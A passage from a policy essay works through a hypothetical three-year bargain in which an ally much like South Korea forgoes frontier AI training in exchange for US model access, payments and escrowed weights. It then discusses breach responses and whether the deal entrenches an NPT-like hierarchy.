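Most of these proposals address producer gains by letting the state keep producing. To get an ally to stop, a bargain would have to offer money, a share of the work (as in Belfield's partnership), and access that Washington could not easily end.

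### A bargain for an ally with a chokepoint

A hypothetical ally much like South Korea hosts American troops, makes a large share of the memory for AI chips, and has developers that can train good models but not frontier ones. A bargain with the United States could run for three years, because the ally's strong position in memory production may not last much longer.

The ally would agree not to let anyone on its territory train a model with more than 10^26 operations, a level that American developers passed in 2025. The limit would stay fixed for the whole term, which avoids arguments over what counts as "frontier". Its companies could keep training smaller models, which would improve as methods improved. The ally would register its advanced chips, admit inspectors to its largest data centres, and promise American chip designers a steady supply of memory.

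In the first month, the ally's citizens and companies would get the same models as ordinary American customers, on the same day. Its AI institute would test new models before release, and vetted staff at its cyber-defence agency would use less restricted versions. Over the rest of the year, about 200 of its engineers would join training teams at American companies. The encrypted weights of each new model would go into a data centre in the ally's territory, with the key in a third country. If chips with trustworthy built-in safeguards became available, the ally could run the models itself.

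The United States would also deposit $3.5 billion with the third country when the agreement was signed, about what South Korea planned to spend on its frontier project. The ally would receive a third of it, roughly $1.2 billion, in the first year.

American military protection would continue even if the ally broke the agreement, because a threat to remove the troops would be hard to believe and could tempt an enemy to attack. In the units of the earlier worked example, accepting would be worth 15 (8 for protection and 7 for secure access). Trying to build frontier AI would be worth 8 for protection minus 5 in costs, plus 14 after a success (12 in economic gains and 2 in extra security) or 6 after a failure. The ally should therefore accept unless it puts its chance of success above 75%, or above about 88% if the payment is worth another unit.

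### If either side defaults

The two governments would agree on the consequences of a breach beforehand, so that neither had to improvise during a quarrel.

| Event | First response | If it continues for a month |
|---|---|---|
| The ally trains above the limit | Inspectors visit, and the United States stops sending new weights | Payments and sales of the newest chips stop until the ally complies |
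| The ally passes on weights | The United States stops sending new weights | The ally loses the encrypted copies and may use only American servers |
| The United States cuts off access | The third country releases the key on the third day, and the ally may start training | The ally receives the remaining money and may serve American memory orders last |
| The United States holds back new models from the ally alone | The two governments consult | The ally may treat the delay as a cut-off |
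| The United States suspends a dangerous model for everyone, including Americans | Neither side pays a penalty | The ally may leave on four months' notice |

After an American cut-off, the ally would first rely on the released weights, then slow its memory deliveries to put pressure on Washington. Restarting frontier training would take much longer, so the 200 engineers would matter more as the agreement went on.

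If the ally broke its promise, it would keep any weights it had already unlocked. O'Keefe warned about this problem, and the encryption only limits it. Washington could stop chip sales, but the ally could retaliate by withholding memory chips, so both governments would have good reason to settle.

The ally would probably be more willing to sign than the United States. Washington would give up the right to reserve its best models for Americans, a right it used in June 2026, and Congress would have to approve the money. In return, the United States would get one fewer possible competitor and a secure supply of memory for three years. The memory might well be worth more, since the ally would probably have failed to reach the frontier anyway.

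### Would the bargain fix a hierarchy?

India has long refused to sign the NPT, partly because it considers the division between nuclear-weapon states and everyone else discriminatory. Belfield expects critics to make the same complaint about his Secure Chips Agreement, and to call it arrogant overreach. He replies that American export controls already divide countries into those that can buy the best chips and those that cannot, and that under an agreement countries would at least know how to get them.

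This is a reasonable argument for preferring the agreement to export controls imposed by Washington alone. It is a weaker argument for asking allies to stop training frontier models, since Britain and South Korea can already buy the chips and build whatever they like. The bargain would place them in a lower tier that does not exist today. The NPT's nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, though they have done little about it, whereas an AI bargain would normally leave American companies free to pull further ahead.

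The objection is weaker, though not fully answered, when the agreement is voluntary and short. A government that accepts payment for three years and can then leave has given up less than one that has renounced a technology for good. But if the American lead grew quickly during those years, the right to leave would be worth little.

A limit that binds everyone would be fairer. Finke's cap would apply to the United States as well as its allies, and O'Keefe's safety rules would cover American developers. Washington would find either proposal harder to accept than a bargain that restrains only its allies, because it would have to slow or regulate its own companies.

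The worked bargain is also unfair to countries that have nothing to withhold. The ally gets $3.5 billion because it makes memory chips and might train a frontier model, while Kenya, which can do neither, gets nothing. O'Keefe would let poorer members help decide what benefits they receive, which addresses this better than a series of private bargains. But it would cost more, since the guarantor would be paying many countries that were never going to build frontier AI.
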